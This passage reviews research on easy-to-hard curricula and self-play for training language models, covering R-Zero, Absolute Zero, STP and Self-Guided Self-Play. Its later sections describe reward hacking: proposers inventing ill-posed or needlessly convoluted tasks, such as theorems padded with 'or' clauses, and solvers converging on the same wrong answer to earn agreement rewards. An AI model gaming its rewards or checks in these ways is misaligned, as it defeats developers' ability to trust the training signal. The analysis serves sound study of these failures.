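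The hard problems in this experiment were also hard only by the standards of primary-school mathematics, and the models could already solve many of them some of the time. Pikus and colleagues report that only training on the hardest tenth improved results on AIME, a much harder competition. However, that test had 15 questions, and the number solved rose from five to six.

### Training on one level at a time

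Kordi and colleagues measured transfer between difficulty groups in more detail. For each of their six datasets, they fine-tuned a model on one of the ten groups for five passes through the data and tested it on the other nine. They did this for every group with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and compared each result with the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

Transfer was best between neighbouring groups and weakened as the gap in difficulty grew, and training sometimes left the model worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups but much less well on the harder half. On the reasoning tasks in BBH, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. But fine-tuning on the science questions in ARC had almost no effect, whatever the gap in difficulty, and on GSM8K there was moderate transfer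 for Qwen models but little for Llama models.

Each group held a tenth of a dataset, which is about 1,200 questions for MMLU-Pro but only about 130 for GSM8K and 76 for MuSR. Kordi and colleagues also used a single random seed, so the broad pattern across models and datasets is more reliable than any one comparison.

### Different measures or different training?

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to human measures of difficulty, which correlate weakly with difficulty for models. This would make transfer look better than it is. If a human measure has a correlation of 0.3 with difficulty for models, the gap in model difficulty between its "easy" and "hard" groups is only about 30% as large as it would be with a perfect measure, so training on either group would give similar results. Dividing the data into two or three groups instead of ten also hides how well training transfers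 across wide gaps in difficulty.

But the choice of measure can't explain all the differences between studies' results. Hase and colleagues also found strong transfer when they sorted questions by models' errors. Ding and colleagues used students' results to rate competition problems and models' results to rate GSM8K, yet transfer was best for both when training and test difficulty matched. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Pikus and colleagues rated GSM8K problems by their difficulty for models, as did Kordi and colleagues, but the two studies used different training methods and reached different conclusions.

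This suggests that differences in training methods explain more of the conflict than differences in difficulty measures. Nobody has varied the two independently across these datasets, so the evidence doesn't show exactly how much each contributes. The choice of comparison also matters. Suppose accuracy is 40% without training, 41.8% after training on easy tasks and 42% after training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues' formula gives 90%, because easy training achieves 1.8 of the 2 points gained from hard training, while Kordi and colleagues' method shows a gain of 1.8 points.

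The best direct comparison of training methods comes from Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They used artificial word problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, and trained models on the easier levels with each method. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy on harder, unseen levels if the model had some ability to begin with. Supervised fine-tuning helped less and sometimes left the model worse than before training. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that trained on word problems of one to five steps:

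| Steps in the problem | Before training | Trained in random order | Trained from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 90% | 91% |
| 6 | 16% | 87% | 86% |
| 8 | 18% | 71% | 73% |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| 11–18 | 3% | 27% | 28% |

Transfer still weakens as the gap in difficulty grows, but the model solves most ten-step problems after training on problems half as long. Kordi and colleagues' results may therefore understate how well reinforcement learning on easy tasks prepares a model for hard ones. However, the longer problems in this experiment follow the same rules as the shorter ones, while a harder exam question may need knowledge that an easier one doesn't.

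### Does the order of tasks matter?

The last two columns of the table are nearly identical. Mordig and colleagues found that training in easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order across their models and datasets, with either training method. Hard-to-easy and mixed schedules made no consistent difference either.

One explanation is that a model trained with reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks already progresses from easier to harder ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues found this for multiplication, where the model started to learn harder tasks once it had mastered slightly easier ones. If this explanation is right, a developer needs to include a suitable range of difficulty but doesn't need to put the tasks in order, though some attempts on hard tasks are wasted. Mordig and colleagues compared models after a fixed number of updates and acknowledge that order might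 affect how quickly a model learns. They also tested only models of up to 9 billion parameters.

The order of training tasks can affect which ones the model ends up good at. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on logic tasks, found that training from easy to hard favoured hard tasks, while the reverse order favoured easy ones. A uniform mix did better overall than either order. Adding 20% of earlier tasks back into each stage mainly helped with the easier levels, which suggests that models partly forget old skills as training moves on.

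Other researchers have found that ordering tasks by difficulty can help. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) held the data and training budget fixed and found that order could substantially change results in mathematical reasoning. Stronger models benefited from easy-to-hard order on simpler tasks, while hard-to-easy order often worked better for weaker models and on harder tasks. Which order worked better also depended on how difficulty was measured, so developers can't assume that easy tasks should come first.

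*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that ordering data by simple properties of the text, such as its length, worked better than shuffling the same data during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from general text. But the comparison covered only three settings, all chosen because ordered training had reached its best performance early, and this choice may have favoured ordering.

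A curriculum that adapts to the model may do better than a fixed order. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through training. The overall ranking of the problems stayed fairly stable, but many moved into or out of the medium range, so a list of medium problems made before training went out of date. The researchers therefore remeasured success rates during training and compared two schedules. One always used problems of medium difficulty for the current model, and the other moved through five bands from easy to hard.

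Training only on medium problems gave a test accuracy of 64.5%. Moving on to the fourth band raised this to 65.9%, but continuing to the fifth lowered it to 64.1%. The differences are small and come from three runs per schedule, but they suggest that the problems with the strongest training signal aren't always the best ones to end training on.

*PAC* (2026) describes another adaptive curriculum, which chose among three kinds of reasoning task at three levels of difficulty. It beat the best competing method on the hard level and on an even harder level not used in training. On the two easier levels, it was within 1.1% of the best. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adjusting the difficulty, because the method also changed the mix of tasks.

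### A theory of when easy-to-hard training helps

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, work out conditions under which training on tasks in easy-to-hard order should beat training on a fixed mixture of tasks. Their theory covers imitation, not reinforcement learning. In each round, the model answers n questions and trains on the answers that pass a verifier.

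If the model's average success rate is V, about nV answers pass the verifier. A better model therefore gets more training data from the same number of questions, which makes the next model better still. Leaving out a small correction, the theory guarantees with high probability that the next model's success rate is at least

1 − γ − K/√V

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average. K falls by half when n, the number of questions per round, is four times as large.

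Suppose γ is 0.05 and K is 0.2. A model that starts at 30% has a guaranteed success rate of 58% after one round, 69% after two and 71% after three. The guarantee then levels off at just over 71%, because a round produces at most n correct answers and some error from limited data always remains. With four times as many questions, the limit rises to 84%.

The same formula explains why starting difficulty matters. With these values, a model that starts below about 5% gets too few correct answers for the guarantee to grow. A model that starts at 80% is already above the limit, so the theory doesn't guarantee any improvement.

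Liu and colleagues' experiments broadly fit this pattern. On an easy set of mathematics questions, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 37.0% to 54.4% in three rounds, while Qwen3-32B, which started at 97.9%, fell to 96.7%. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B started at 3.0% and made no lasting progress. The number of questions also mattered. Qwen3-8B, which started at 27.5% on GSM8K, fell to 23.5% with 600 questions per round but rose to 30.7% with 2,400.

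To study curricula, they compare two schedules with the same number of questions. One trains on a single level per round, from easiest to hardest, and the other uses an equal mixture of all levels in every round. The theory gives the curriculum a better guarantee on the full mixture under these conditions:

- Each round has enough questions. Below a critical number, the range of starting success rates for which the curriculum has a provable advantage shrinks sharply.
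- The model starts with a success rate high enough to produce useful data, but low enough to leave room for improvement.
- Success rates fall by a moderate and predictable factor from one level to the next. If the factor is too small, the order hardly matters, and if it is too large, the model gets too few correct answers when it moves up.
- The levels keep the same order of difficulty for every model that training might produce.

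In an artificial shortest-path task, the curriculum's advantage was usually largest when the success rate fell by roughly 13–29% from the first level to the second, for example from 50% to between 35% and 44%. For models that started with a success rate of 35–55%, the curriculum in most cases began to give better results at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

Results on standard mathematics problems were more mixed. Liu and colleagues tested ten types of problem, each with easy, medium and hard levels, and varied how strictly the curriculum separated the levels. On sums with several additions and subtractions, complete separation beat the fixed mixture by 10.6 points. When the other levels together made up about 13% of each round, the advantage increased to 17.1 points. On finding a root to the nearest whole number, complete separation did 6.6 points worse than the mixture.

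Complete separation did worse than the mixture on four of the ten types and was the best setting on only one. Ordering probably matters less in general than it did on these ten, because Liu and colleagues left out types whose levels differed little in difficulty or whose results varied little between schedules.

### What a developer can't observe

A developer with a verifier can choose the number of questions and estimate the model's current success rate at each level. To choose a schedule with the theory, they would also need to know how those success rates will change during training. Liu and colleagues estimated the gaps between levels from the initial model, but the theory's conditions apply to every model that training might pass through, and a gap that is moderate at first may not be moderate after two rounds.

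The theory also depends on how evenly success is spread across questions. It assumes that all but a share γ of questions have a success rate of at least a fraction c of the average. A developer can estimate c and γ for the current model by having it attempt each question many times, but can't do this for models that don't exist yet.

The theory assumes that training could produce only a finite number of different models, and this number is the hardest quantity to estimate. K increases with this number. With 2,400 questions per round, the guarantee of steady improvement requires fewer than about 2²⁵⁶ possible models, even with the most favourable values of the other constants. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. Liu and colleagues argue that the relevant number is much smaller, because fine-tuning a strong model explores relatively few directions,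 but they don't measure it.

The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to try than for calculating a schedule. It suggests using more questions per round and avoiding large jumps in difficulty, but a developer would still have to test whether a curriculum works better than a mixture on their own tasks.

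## What goes wrong when a model is rewarded for inventing hard tasks?

A developer can avoid choosing a schedule altogether by letting a proposer invent the tasks. The proposer's reward then determines how hard the tasks become, and in most systems that reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, or seems to succeed. Sound tasks at the edge of the solver's ability earn a high reward, but so can three kinds of bad task:

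- **Tasks with wrong answers.** The question is sound, but the answer used to mark the solver's attempts is wrong.
- **Ill-posed tasks.** The question is ambiguous, contradicts itself or leaves out information, so it has no single correct answer.
- **Tasks that are hard for useless reasons.** The question and answer are both sound, but the difficulty comes from something like needless length, and practice at it doesn't help with the tasks the developer cares about.

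### Two rewards for the proposer

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues give the proposer a reward of 1 − p̂ if the solver succeeds in some of its attempts but not all, and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is a measured success rate, because a code executor supplies the correct answer. In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues use 1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|, where p̂ is only the agreement rate, the share of attempts that match the most common answer. With ten attempts, the rewards compare as follows:

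| Matching attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward is highest at one half, where the solver's training signal is also strongest. Absolute Zero's reward seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never manages, but such tasks often fail every attempt and earn nothing. For a task with a true success rate p and k attempts, the average reward is

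(1 − p) − (1 − p)^k

With ten attempts, the proposer's expected reward is 0.35 at p = 0.05, peaks at 0.70 at about p = 0.23, and falls to 0.50 at p = 0.5. Absolute Zero's proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four.

Absolute Zero has three types of task, which differ in what the solver has to work out. Suppose a program adds the two largest numbers in a list, so that the input [3, 9, 4] produces the output 13:

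- **Deduction:** work out the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce 13. The list [6, 7] would also do.
- **Induction:** write the program, given examples of inputs and outputs.

Before each proposal, the model sees some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. It loses up to a full point for proposals that are badly formatted or don't run. After training only on these coding tasks, two models with 7 billion parameters improved on mathematics benchmarks by averages of 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. Larger models gained more. In a family of models specialised in code, the overall gain was 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

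The executor almost eliminates wrong answers, and a program with a fixed input leaves little room for ambiguity, but tasks can still be hard in useless ways. For example, a program that multiplies a dozen long numbers has an exact output, but a solver that makes occasional arithmetic slips might get it right one time in four. The proposer would then get the same reward as for a program based on an idea the solver had only partly learned.

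### A question with two readings

R-Zero has no executor, so all three kinds of bad task can earn a reward. For example, this question has two possible answers: "A bag contains three red balls and two blue ones. Someone draws two balls. What is the probability that both are red?" If the first ball goes back into the bag before the second draw, which the question doesn't specify, the answer is 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25. If it doesn't, the answer is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.

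Suppose a question has two readings, and the solver assumes each one in five of its ten attempts. The two answers tie for most common, so p̂ is 0.5 whichever one the system picks, and the proposer earns the full reward, 1 − 2|0.5 − 0.5| = 1. The proposer earns the same reward for a sound problem that the solver gets right five times out of ten. More attempts wouldn't distinguish the two questions, because the underlying rate is one half for both.

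Training the solver on the sound problem reinforces the correct answer, but training it on the ambiguous one reinforces whichever answer won the vote, say 9/25, and penalises the other. Afterwards the solver may answer 9/25 nearly every time. It has only learned to assume that the ball goes back, although the rise in its agreement rate from 50% to almost 100% looks like progress. The proposer now gets almost no reward for this question, so it has to find another on which the solver's answers are split.

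One possible fix is to check how the other half of the answers are distributed. When a solver fails a sound problem, its wrong answers are often scattered, whereas a question with two readings produces two large groups of matching answers. The filter in *Learning What to Practice* (2026) therefore also requires the most common answer to be clearly ahead of the second. This would remove the question about the balls, but not a question on which the solver usually makes the same mistake, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

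Wrong answers are a particular risk for R-Zero because it selects questions with split votes, where its answers are least reliable. If nine of ten attempts agree, their answer is probably right, but the filter discards the question as too easy. If only four agree, the question goes into the training set with an answer that the other six contradict.

### R-Zero's gains

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model, one as proposer and one as solver. In each iteration, the proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains for 15 steps on those that pass the agreement filter (three to seven matching answers out of ten). To discourage repetition, the system groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the proposer's reward.

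Huang and colleagues compared three iterations of this procedure with a version in which the proposer wrote questions without any training. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, from the paper's table of main results:

| Model | Before training | Untrained proposer | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 |
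| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 |

Some averages differ elsewhere in the paper. For example, its chart of progress over time shows the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at 49.07 after three iterations, not 49.93. By either figure, R-Zero clearly improved the model without outside questions or answers. But the reward for difficulty accounts for only part of the improvement. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, about two-thirds of the gain came from questions written by an untrained proposer.

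To find out what the filter and the repetition penalty contribute, Huang and colleagues removed each in turn from the 4-billion-parameter model's training:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.07 | 31.15 |
| No filter | 47.35 | 26.69 |
| No repetition penalty | 45.76 | 28.73 |

In mathematics, keeping the questions varied mattered more than filtering them by agreement. General reasoning scores were 4.46 points lower without the filter according to this table, although the paper's text gives a loss of over six. The experiment doesn't show how much of this loss comes from difficulty, because the filter removes easy questions and also some that are probably ill-posed.

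### Why did it decline?

R-Zero's gains didn't last. The table below shows each model's average mathematics score after each iteration and the share of voted answers that Gemini, a model from Google, judged correct.

| Iteration | 0.6B parameters | 1.7B parameters | 4B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.77 | 32.71 | 42.58 |
| 1 | 27.39 (70.6%) | 39.19 (69.4%) | 48.06 (71.0%) |
| 2 | 27.15 (53.4%) | 39.20 (55.2%) | 48.44 (56.2%) |
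| 3 | 25.05 (50.8%) | 37.03 (52.2%) | 49.07 (48.8%) |
| 4 | 25.15 (44.0%) | 38.27 (45.2%) | 46.52 (42.2%) |

After four iterations, all three models still scored well above where they started, but below their peaks. By then, more than half of the answers used to train them were wrong.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless doubt that wrong answers are the main cause of the decline. They point out that the smallest model began to decline when about 70% of its training answers were right, while the largest was still improving when 48.8% were. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may reduce diversity or amplify a model's biases.

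Their argument about timing is weak because they date the smallest model's decline from a fall of 0.24 points, which could easily be chance. The first fall of more than one point came in the third iteration for the two smaller models and in the fourth for the largest. In each case, only 42–52% of the answers were right. The middle model recovered slightly as its answers got worse, so there is no clear threshold, but wrong answers could still well be a major cause of the declines.

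It is difficult to judge whether the voted answers are correct. In a separate check, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three iterations and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The accuracy of the voted answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%, a much smaller decline than the one measured with Gemini. They also had the solver from the first iteration attempt all three sets. Its accuracy fell from 59% to 53% and then 47%, which they interpret as evidence that the proposer was writing harder questions. But an ambiguous question has no correct answer for GPT-4o to give, so a growing share of ill-posed questions would also lower the solver's accuracy.

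That share did grow when Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero again on the 4-billion-parameter model in *Questioning the Questions*. They had GPT-5.6-Sol check 200 questions from each round, and the proportion that were valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, only 27.64% were valid. These figures imply that an ill-posed question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one. We would expect this from the example of the coloured balls, and it contradicts the idea that the filter works as quality control. The filter can still improve training overall, because it also removes questions that are too easy.

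Ambiguity was not even the most common defect. Li and colleagues classified 1,317 ill-posed questions from the solver's training sets:

| Defect | Share |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Badly formed or other | 6.0% |

A contradictory question can split the vote as an ambiguous one does, if the solver ignores different conditions in different attempts.

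To test whether ill-posed questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were ill-posed in one version, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while changing their difficulty as little as possible. Training on the unrepaired set raised the model's mathematics score only from 46.17 to 46.54, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.91. A much stronger model wrote the repairs and may have improved the questions in other ways too, but this is good evidence that ill-posed questions contribute to the decline.

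Over a longer run, R-Zero's score peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 by the tenth, more than 11 points below the untrained model. By then, about half of the proposer's questions were still valid, but the solver's voted answer was right on only 2.06% of those that could be checked. Wrong answers and ill-posed questions occur together, and each probably makes the other worse. A solver trained on bad questions gives worse answers, and its votes then determine both the next round's training answers and the proposer's reward.

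The questions also became repetitive, despite the penalty. The five most common types of exercise made up 17% of the training questions in the first round and 69% by the fifth. The penalty compares wording, so it misses repeated exercises that are worded differently. The most common type was spread across 22 of the groups the penalty uses. If a type fills 22% of a batch but is split into 22 equal groups, each question is penalized by 0.01 instead of 0.22.

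R-Zero was less stable when one model both wrote and solved the questions. Huang and colleagues found that this version's score peaked at 47.31 after one iteration and fell to 43.89 after four, when only about a third of its voted answers were right. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but the executor supplies the answers, so the model can't be rewarded for being confident in a wrong answer.

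### Theorems that are true but not worth proving

Formal mathematics removes most of these problems. The proposer writes a theorem in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, and the solver has to write a proof that the checker accepts. The theorem has one exact meaning and an accepted proof is correct, but the checker can't determine whether the theorem is worth proving.

It even accepts some theorems that would count as ill-posed in R-Zero. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other has a proof. If the contradiction is hard to spot, the theorem is hard to prove, and rewarding the proposer for difficulty encourages it to write more theorems of this kind.

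Two earlier systems used self-play to prove theorems. Minimo, as Chen and Li describe it, trains a prover from scratch and restricts what the proposer can write so that every conjecture is well formed. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) starts from a language model already trained on formal proofs. Its proposer receives a known theorem with its proof, plus a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related conjecture. The solver tries to prove each conjecture 32 times. The proposer then trains on the conjectures that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.

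Self-play helped here because the solver was learning little from the existing theorems. At one point in an experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker, only 131 of the solver's 2.5 million attempted proofs of theorems it had not yet solved were correct, but it proved at least 47% of the invented conjectures. In Lean, STP eventually proved 28.5% of the LeanWorkbook collection, about double the previous best of 13.2%.

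Dong and Ma expected the proposer to exploit a reward based only on success rate, and added three safeguards:

- The proof of the conjecture must use the lemma that the proposer received.
- An "elegancy filter" removes the fifth of the conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement, since a long statement with a short proof is probably complicated for no good reason.
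- A weighting step favours conjectures that resemble the unproved theorems, so that the proposer doesn't settle on one topic.

Some odd conjectures still got through. One is that when xⁿ − 1 is divided by x − 1, the remainder is at most 1. This is true, but the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma think the conjecture may help the model connect algebra with number theory, though they doubt anyone would include it in a problem collection.

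### Self-Guided Self-Play

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-play stops improving over long runs because the proposer learns to write artificially complicated problems. The proposed remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the Guide, which scores how useful each invented theorem looks. All three roles start from the same model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

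The aim is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems, which range from school to undergraduate mathematics. Bailey and colleagues got them by sampling 5,000 machine-translated problems, after removing easy ones, and then discarding those that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target not yet proved, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
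2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each invented theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each invented theorem against its target.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts, and the proposer trains on its rewards.

The proposer's reward is the product of two scores. The first is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on the invented theorem. It is 0 if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in that round. The second is the Guide's score:

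relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes assumptions that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0.

Suppose the solver proves an invented theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide rates it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The first score is 0.75 and the second is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so multiplying them gives a reward of 4.5 before the system rescales all the rewards in the round. A convoluted theorem that the solver proves in only one of eight attempts gets a higher first score, 0.875, but if the Guide rates its complexity 3, its reward is 0.

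### What happened without the Guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score from the reward, the proposer's theorems changed after about 4 million attempted proofs. Over 80% of them came to have conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times as long as the targets' conclusions.

A proposer could exploit the reward by using "or" to make an easy theorem harder to prove without making the mathematics any deeper. Suppose the solver can always prove that n² ≥ n for every whole number n. The proposer earns nothing for that theorem because it is too easy. The proposer can instead write "n² ≥ n, or n is a cube, or n + 1 is prime, or n is less than 5", which is true because its first part is. If the solver picks one of the four parts at random and tries to prove it for every n, it succeeds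 one time in four, and the first score rises from 0 to 0.75.

The solver proved many more of these theorems than of those written under the Guide, which gave it more to train on. Even so, the version with the Guide had proved more of the targets at every point in training. From curves fitted to the results, Bailey and colleagues estimate that it would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. They warn against reading much into differences below 1.1%, and this one is only 1.6 points, so the long-run advantage is small and rather uncertain.

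That loss is surprisingly small, given that most of the invented theorems had become useless. One reason may be that the solver also attempted every target in every round, so it kept some useful practice whatever the proposer did. The invented theorems also came with correct proofs. In R-Zero, bad questions eventually left the model worse than before training, while here the useless theorems mostly wasted effort. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest that hard but useless problems do less damage than wrong answers and ill-posed questions.

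Showing the proposer a target mattered more than the Guide did. In another run without the Guide, the proposer received only a general request for an interesting theorem. It produced many theorems of suitable difficulty, as measured by success rate, but training on them did not help the solver prove more targets than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

Bailey and colleagues also tried leaving the proposer untrained, which prevents it from learning to exploit the reward. This worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than training the proposer without the Guide. The solver soon learned to prove the kinds of theorem that the untrained proposer writes, and then had no useful ones left to train on.

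The full method's estimated long-run success rate was 7% higher than that of the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning tested. After 200 rounds, the model had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. DeepSeek's version is almost 100 times as large. The full method also overtook STP after about a million attempted proofs.

The gain is clearest on the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved in 4 million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of them, though in 8 million attempts. As the solver got closer to proving a target, it also trained on more of the theorems invented for that target. This fits the idea that the invented theorems helped it reach the target, but a solver improving for other reasons would also prove more of these theorems.

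The gain also depended on how the solver trained. With CISPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares attempts within a group, the solver's answers soon became almost identical across attempts, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer received no reward in either case and stopped learning, and the system did no better than CISPO without self-play.

### Who decides what is useful?

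Bailey and colleagues' central hypothesis is that a language model can tell whether solving a smaller problem would help to solve a larger one. Their experiment supports this only in part, because people did some of the judging. The researchers developed the Guide's instructions during a long test run, in which they read the invented theorems, identified flaws and told the Guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. Under the final instructions, the Guide gives high complexity ratings to conclusions that join unrelated statements with "or", which is the flaw that appeared when there was no Guide.

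At first, the Guide produced a score in the right format only 54.7% of the time, so Bailey and colleagues trained it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. They did this to fix the format, but the Guide may also have learned some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement from the examples.

The Guide doesn't change during training, while the proposer keeps learning what earns a high score. The Guide's scores stayed high for 200 rounds, and the theorems stayed about as long as the targets. In a longer run, the proposer might still find theorems that score well despite a flaw the Guide's instructions don't mention, such as a hidden contradiction. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will need a Guide that also learns, perhaps to give high scores to the kinds of theorem that quickly led to a proof of their target.

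## Do validity checks and measured learning matter more than difficulty?

R-Zero's performance declined as more of its questions were ill-posed and more of its answers were wrong. If defects like these usually cause collapse, a better measure of difficulty won't prevent it, and developers should work on checking tasks instead. Even among valid tasks, difficulty may be the wrong target, because a model can learn much more from one task than from another with the same success rate.

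### A check that ignores difficulty

To separate the effects of checks and rewards, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, ran self-play on Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. One model with 4 billion parameters played both roles. The researchers varied three things:

- **The check:** when it was on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully twice with the same output. When it was off, any proposal in a readable format got in.
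- **The solver's reward:** the solver earned its reward either for matching the executor's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts.
- **The proposer's reward:** this was always 1 minus the solver's success rate, but "success" meant matching either the executor's output or the output that the proposer claimed.

The experiments covered seven of the eight combinations, in Python and in a small artificial language where every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

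| Check | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Executor | Executor | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Executor | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Executor | Executor | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Executor | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Executor | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

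Every run improved with the validity check on, even when the solver's only reward was for agreeing with itself. Without it, all four Python runs collapsed, but in the artificial language only the two runs with the agreement reward did, while the other two stayed near their starting accuracy. The gains in the artificial language are less certain than those in Python, because a test of 150 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points.

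The Python runs collapsed in two ways. Solvers with the agreement reward learned to give the same answer in every attempt, and within about 200 steps they earned almost the full reward with accuracy near zero. Solvers with the executor reward ran out of questions with a definite answer, because the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output can change from one run to the next. For example, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time. The artificial language has no such programs, so solvers with the executor reward did not need the check there.

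When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the check was off, the run collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used the executor's output, which gave a more accurate success rate. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on a single wrong answer.

The check doesn't have to be perfect. Pu and colleagues also let invalid programs through with a fixed probability, in runs where neither reward used the executor. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy hardly changed. As the probability rose from 20% to 40%, test accuracy on output prediction fell from 0.651 to 0.004. At 40%, a broader average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed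 the collapse. In another run, they kept the check strict for 150 steps and then let in invalid programs at 5%. This did more damage than using 5% from the start, which suggests results vary quite a lot between runs.

These results are a serious objection to treating difficulty as the main obstacle, because the check doesn't test for difficulty. Even a program that returns its input unchanged would pass. But all seven combinations also rewarded the proposer for difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show that a system can do without such a reward, only that the reward isn't enough.

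The check also prevented collapse but did not keep the model improving. In the run that used the executor for both rewards, the solver learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly as it repeated old tasks, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. In another run with a strict check, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the pool by the end. Pu and colleagues think this happened because too few valid tasks were at a difficulty that suited the solver, not because of the check.

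Running a program twice also takes unusually little compute for a validity check. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a stricter check for optimisation problems stated in ordinary language. The solver receives only the description and must write both a formal model and working code, which the system checks separately. No comparable check exists for a request to summarise a report.

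### Does aiming at a particular difficulty help?

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's proposer reward with one that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero, which uses a reward of the same shape, must owe its gains to other parts of the system.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Absolute Zero's original reward also depends on difficulty, so Chae and colleagues were comparing two difficulty targets. Their result suggests only that the exact target matters little.

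In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of withholding difficulty information from the proposer. Their proposer writes formal specifications for Rust programs, and the solver writes programs to meet them. The verifier Verus accepts a program only if it can prove that the program meets its specification for every permitted input. The proposer doesn't train. It is normally shown 12 earlier problems, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's latest success rate, and told to write a new problem at one of those levels.

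The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and averaged nine scores from three benchmarks:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.31 |
| No difficulty labels | 40.87 |
| Same example problems in every prompt | 38.71 |
| No check on solutions before training | 27.90 |

Removing the check on solutions lowered the score by about six times as many points as removing the difficulty labels did. Varying the examples also mattered more than the labels, and it produced about two and a half times as many distinct problems as using the same examples throughout. However, using the same examples also prevented the prompt from being adjusted as the solver improved, so difficulty may explain part of the resulting drop in score.

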